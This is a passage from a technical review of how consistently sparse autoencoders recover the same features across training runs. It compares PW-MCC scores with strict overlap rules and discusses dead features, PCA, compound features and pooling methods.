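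Paulo and Belrose use a strict rule for counting a feature as shared. They match the features of the two SAEs twice, once by decoder directions and once by encoder directions, the rows of the encoder matrix that determine when each feature is active. A feature is shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. EleutherAI, their research group, had explained the threshold in an earlier blog post by noting that it excludes over 99% of the features on which the two matchings disagree.

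Paulo and Belrose ran most of their experiments on Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two models that Song and colleagues chose. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The blog post gave the shared fraction as 53%, and the paper gives 42%. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. The features active most often tended to recur in all the runs, and the rarest in none of the others. But many features without a counterpart were active more often than ones that recurred in every run, so consistency tracks frequency less closely than the table above suggests.

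The preprint by Song and colleagues misreported Paulo and Belrose's overlap figure as "sometimes as low as 30% for Standard SAEs", although the 30% came from a TopK SAE. This made TopK look like the solution to a problem that Paulo and Belrose had found in TopK SAEs. The ACL version drops "for Standard SAEs" but doesn't identify the type of SAE.

### Why the levels differ

The results conflict on how consistent SAEs are, with 30% or 42% against a score of about 0.80, and on which type of SAE is more consistent.

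Much of the first conflict comes from the measure. PW-MCC gives partial credit to a pair of features with a cosine of 0.6, while a threshold of 0.7 counts the pair as not shared. The two "yellow" features would also fail that threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) matched a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens to one trained on 500 million, and the results varied widely by measure. The average decoder similarity was 0.454, the two matchings agreed on a partner for 67% of features, and only 2.2% of features passed the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose.

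The measure does not explain the whole difference, though. According to the EleutherAI post, features on which the two matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33. The average over the whole dictionary must lie between these numbers, so it is below the 0.82 that Song and colleagues report for the same language model. The comparison is rough because the post averages encoder and decoder similarities, while PW-MCC uses only the decoder.

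Several differences in training could account for the rest:

- **Dictionary width.** Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows, and theirs were twice as large as those of Song and colleagues on Pythia.
- **Active features.** They also found that overlap falls as $k$ rises. Song and colleagues ended up with the lowest $k$ they tried on Pythia, which would favour a high score. On Gemma, however, $k=80$ beat both 20 and 40.
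- **Model size.** Overlap was much lower on Llama than on smaller models, but Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary in proportion to the model's activations, so their comparison across models cannot separate the two effects.
- **Layer type.** On GPT-2 and another small model, SmolLM, SAEs on MLP outputs overlapped more than SAEs on the residual stream. On Pythia they did not.
- **Training length.** Overlap rises with training, and Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens on Pythia, 16 times as many as Song and colleagues. This difference should have made their SAEs more consistent, so it makes the gap harder to explain.

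Details of the training recipe may matter more than any of these. The TopK SAEs that Jedryszek and Crook trained on Pythia-70M without a weight penalty had 16,384 features and used the residual stream, much like those of Song and colleagues. Yet the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour in another run was at most 0.32, compared with about 0.18 by chance. One-to-one matching can only lower the 0.32. So a TopK SAE can score 0.8 or barely beat chance, and researchers can't predict which from its type.

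### Why the ranking differs

Each side has a theoretical reason for its ranking, though neither is conclusive. Song and colleagues argue that exact sparsity brings TopK closer to the conditions under which a dictionary is unique. In the version of their paper published at ICLR in 2026, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK is less consistent because its activation function is discontinuous, which may give training more places to get stuck.

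Layer type might explain the reversed ranking, since Paulo and Belrose worked mainly on MLP outputs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also found SAEs with an L1 penalty more consistent than TopK ones on MLP outputs, at every similarity threshold. But Gerasimov and colleagues got the same ranking on GPT-2's residual stream, using 16,384 features and comparing only decoder directions. At a little over 60 active features per token, 81% of the ReLU SAE's features recurred in nearly every run, against 52% for TopK, though the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83% against 89%). So layer type, dictionary width or the encoder requirement alone probably doesn't reverse the ranking. The choice between an average and a yes-or-no match is also an unlikely cause, because ReLU stayed ahead at every threshold they tried.

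Dead features, which are almost never active, are a better candidate. Training hardly changes them, so they should match between runs only by chance. Song and colleagues found more of them in Standard and JumpReLU SAEs than in TopK and Gated ones on Pythia, and the Standard SAE's similarities peaked near zero. If the Standard SAE's live features were as consistent as those of the TopK SAE, at 0.82, and its dead ones matched only at the chance level of 0.14, about half its dictionary would have to be dead to produce its overall score of 0.474. Song and colleagues don't report the score for live features alone, which would show whether dead features explain the result.

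The training code may have contributed. Gerasimov and colleagues added a term to the loss that revives dead features. Song and colleagues built on an open-source package that Ghosh and colleagues also used, and Ghosh and colleagues list such a term for BatchTopK and Matryoshka but not for ReLU. If Song and colleagues kept the same defaults, they trained their TopK SAEs with this term and their Standard SAEs without it. Dead features might also explain the jump in JumpReLU's score between Pythia and Gemma, but the paper doesn't report how many there were for Gemma.

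Sparsity could also play a part. Song and colleagues compared each type at its own best setting, so the number of active features differed across types. The difference can be large. Ghosh and colleagues used the same list of L1 penalties on Gemma's layer 12. In their ReLU SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, the two weakest penalties produced roughly 900 to 1,300 active features per token, while their BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160.

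The evidence that appears to conflict most directly with the ranking of Song and colleagues comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who used the same Gemma layer but varied the amount of training data, not the seed. Between SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens, 47% of ReLU features passed the strict rule, against 29% for BatchTopK. Two of the three matched pairs they print as examples have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that both SAEs started from the same weights. A dead feature that never moved would then count as shared, which could raise ReLU's percentage.

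None of these studies changes one factor at a time between the setup of Song and colleagues and that of Paulo and Belrose. Some of the missing tests would require no new training. Anyone could compute PW-MCC on the trained SAEs that Paulo and Belrose have published, and Song and colleagues could apply the strict rule to their own SAEs, leaving out the dead features. A fair test of the ranking would require training new TopK and ReLU SAEs with matched sparsity and the same treatment of dead features.

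## Does recurring across runs make a feature more trustworthy?

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique, shows that a method can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA involves no randomness, so two runs on the same data return the same axes and PW-MCC is 1. But the axes are always perpendicular, and there are never more of them than dimensions. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, PCA cannot find them all.

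PCA can fail to recover the true directions even with two concepts in two dimensions. Suppose the concepts' directions are 60° apart and their strengths vary independently and by the same amount. PCA returns the line halfway between the two directions and the line perpendicular to that. The best matching with the true directions has cosines of 0.87 and 0.50, so GT-MCC, their average, is only 0.68.

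SAEs can fail in a similar way if too small a $k$ leads every run to the same incomplete set of features. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high consistency doesn't guarantee that the features are meaningful or that the set is complete.

A low score is more informative than a high one. If two matched features are 60° apart, at least one of them is 30° or more from the true direction. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) similarly argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that when runs disagree, they must also recover the true features poorly. This argument depends on the assumption that both features correspond to the same true feature, which fails under selection ambiguity, when the dictionary is too large.

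There is also some direct evidence that recurrence reflects what a model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. The share of features that recurred across seeds stayed large for the trained model over a wide range of similarity thresholds, but fell sharply for the random one. Features from the random model could still get high scores for their automated descriptions, so those scores did not reveal that the model had learned nothing.

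In the ICML version of their abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The random-weights experiment supports its use as a null check. Its use as a faithfulness filter is more doubtful, because it would remove features that appear by chance in a single run but keep every PCA axis, since these are the same in every run.

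### Is there one correct set of features?

Calling a feature wrong assumes there is a right answer. Leask and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption by comparing SAEs of different sizes, including eight on GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 features.

The stitching method tests whether an SAE's dictionary is complete. If adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If reconstruction gets worse, the added feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.3.

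Leask and colleagues tested whether features are indivisible by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

They explain such compound features with an example of coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but every object then activates two of them. Training for sparsity favours a larger dictionary with nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", because each object then activates only one.

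This evidence is about SAE size, not seeds, so it doesn't show that SAEs of a given size are inconsistent. But it may be a bigger problem for the position paper than inconsistency would be, because the pressure to learn compound features like "blue square" is the same for every seed. Those features could therefore recur in every run and get a perfect consistency score. The meta-SAE evidence is limited, though, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and splitting a direction into parts doesn't prove that the model computes with those parts.

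In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of ambiguity in circuits. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and kept the networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm also matched the network's internal states perfectly under interventions. These explanations all describe one fixed network, so differences between training runs can't cause the ambiguity. A search that always stopped at the same circuit would be perfectly consistent, even though the other circuits fit just as well.

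Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on every feature is hard to reach on real data. They reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful to science when its parts are stable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks consistency is pointless without a canonical set of features, but it doesn't address the worry that stable features may not be the ones the model uses. It also gives little reason to retrain an SAE, because researchers who only want a shared vocabulary can all use one published SAE, whether or not a second run would find the same features. Recurrence matters for the stronger claim that a feature reflects the model and its data rather than one run's starting weights. Researchers can test that claim without believing in a canonical set, and Song and colleagues would have a better reply if they relied on it.

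### The features that do not recur

Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence one feature at a time. They took a feature with decoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ from one of their 96 SAEs and counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

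The mean was about 0.75, but recurrence varied widely between features. About half recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth recurred in 5% or fewer. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

Stable features mattered more in the masking tests, and they also responded to different kinds of text than unstable ones. Typical stable features were active on phrases like "so as to", on reflexive pronouns or on words related to peace. Unstable features often responded to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro" or "wr". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automated descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

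The unstable features may be different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space rather than noise. Suppose two runs each learn $r$ perpendicular features, and both sets span the same $r$-dimensional space. If one set is a rotated version of the other, every cosine between them can be as low as $1/\sqrt{r}$ for some values of $r$. That is 0.71 for two features, 0.50 for four and 0.25 for sixteen. Although the two spaces are identical, PW-MCC falls accordingly because it compares individual vectors.

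Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 true features unrestricted directions and confined another 20 to a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

On GPT-2, the unstable features, those that fail to recur across runs, tend to lie in the same part of activation space each time. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise one run's unstable features from their directions, and it worked almost as well on other runs. The overlap between the spaces that unstable features span in different runs is weaker evidence, because those spaces are large. By the researchers' measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length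 in a space of that size.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest why such regions exist. Many concepts vary continuously. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found that ages, temperatures and colours form curves or surfaces in activation space, while the days of the week form a loop. An SAE can represent a loop with a few features that together span it, or with many features that each cover one stretch. Neither representation is unique, since the spanning features can be rotated and the stretches can begin anywhere. Different seeds can therefore produce what Bhalla and colleagues call "different but equally valid decompositions". This means two SAEs can find different features for a loop-shaped concept and both be correct, which contradicts Nelson and colleagues' claim that two SAEs that find different candidate mechanisms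 can't both be correct.

The two accounts of instability don't fully fit together. Many of the unstable features on GPT-2 are about spelling, and it isn't obvious what continuous quantity would connect words starting with "Tro" to words starting with "wr". But both accounts imply that researchers should compare groups of features as well as single ones. Bhalla and colleagues look for such groups by finding features that tend to activate together or exclude each other. Song and colleagues list subspace alignment among the broader kinds of equivalence that future work should define.

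### Rare features

Gerasimov's unstable features were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, or 1,800 in every million, and the stable ones on 0.44%. A feature that signals deception or a request for help with a weapon might be active on far fewer tokens, so the masking tests provide little evidence about it.

Failure to recur is also hard to interpret when a feature represents a rare concept. In the synthetic experiments by Song and colleagues, SAEs learned too few features to cover the rare clusters. Two runs may therefore learn features for different rare concepts, and both features may be valid. Keeping only the features that recur would discard both.

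Someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour would do better to collect features from all the runs. If each run has an independent one-in-four chance of learning a particular feature, the chance that at least one of eight runs learns it is about 90%. The auditor would then have to check each candidate directly, for example on text that should activate it.

### Attempts to raise stability

Archetypal SAEs require every feature to be a weighted average of real data points, which leaves fewer directions to choose from. According to Nelson and colleagues, this made dictionaries more similar across runs. But the original tests were on vision models, and when Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction. When they changed the training loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, instability fell but reconstruction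 became much worse. A constraint can also raise consistency merely by allowing fewer solutions, as with PCA, so a higher consistency score alone doesn't show that the features are better.

Gerasimov and colleagues had more success with pooling. They gathered the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and a modest number of source runs was enough to achieve this. During this training, some features moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

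It is less clear whether the pooled features are better in other ways. On the SAEBench tests, the pooled dictionary did slightly better at detecting known concepts (0.673 against 0.656) and at automated interpretation (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests that remove features and measure the effect on classifiers, which Chanin advises against using at all. Chanin also found that even the most reliable test, a version of the concept-detection one, does poorly at distinguishing variants of the same SAE design, so these small differences are weak evidence either way.

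Nelson and colleagues point out a problem that a more stable dictionary would not solve. If four features lie in one plane, an encoder can build any point in the plane from the first two or from the last two. Two SAEs could therefore have identical dictionaries, with a PW-MCC of 1, and equal reconstruction error, yet activate different features on the same token.

They measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs by dividing the number of matched features active in both runs by the number active in either. They also made three cumulative changes to the TopK SAE. The first allows negative activations, so that one feature can replace two opposite ones. The second is a penalty that keeps features distinct if they are likely to be active together. The third is an encoder that refines its output over five steps. The table gives their results on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and $k=40$.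 Their dictionary similarity is the same calculation as PW-MCC.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The first row matters most for the position paper. Its dictionary similarity of 0.81 is about what Song and colleagues reported for TopK on the same model, but its overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share only about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical token. Using an SAE to explain what the model is doing on a particular sentence depends on those activations, which PW-MCC doesn't measure.

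The paper's remedies are less impressive than its diagnosis. On one synthetic data set, the three changes together raised dictionary similarity from 0.61 to nearly 1. On Pythia and the vision model DINOv2, no version beat the plain TopK SAE on both reconstruction and dictionary similarity, though allowing negative activations, the simplest of the three changes, gave the highest dictionary similarity on both models. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs must nearly agree in both features and activations under certain conditions, but the guarantee becomes exact only as the reconstruction error approaches zero. They suspect that the difficulty of training causes most of the remaining instability.

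### Has the field adopted the proposal?

Researchers now measure stability across seeds more often, but neither PW-MCC nor any other measure has become standard. Nelson and colleagues adopted the matching procedure of Song and colleagues and added their own measure of activations, while Gerasimov and colleagues preferred reappearance rates. Instability across seeds has nonetheless become part of the standard account of SAEs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it as a separate known failure mode, alongside dead and duplicated features. They also propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims.

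One way to decide is to apply the checks from Chanin's audit of benchmarks to PW-MCC. Chanin tested how much each benchmark score changes when the test is rerun on the same SAE, whether it agrees with the truth on synthetic SAEs, and whether it can distinguish stages of training. PW-MCC would probably do well on the first check, since matching two fixed dictionaries involves no randomness, and on the third, since it rose steadily during training for all seven SAE types. The second check is harder for PW-MCC, because it agreed closely with the truth only when the dictionary was the right size.
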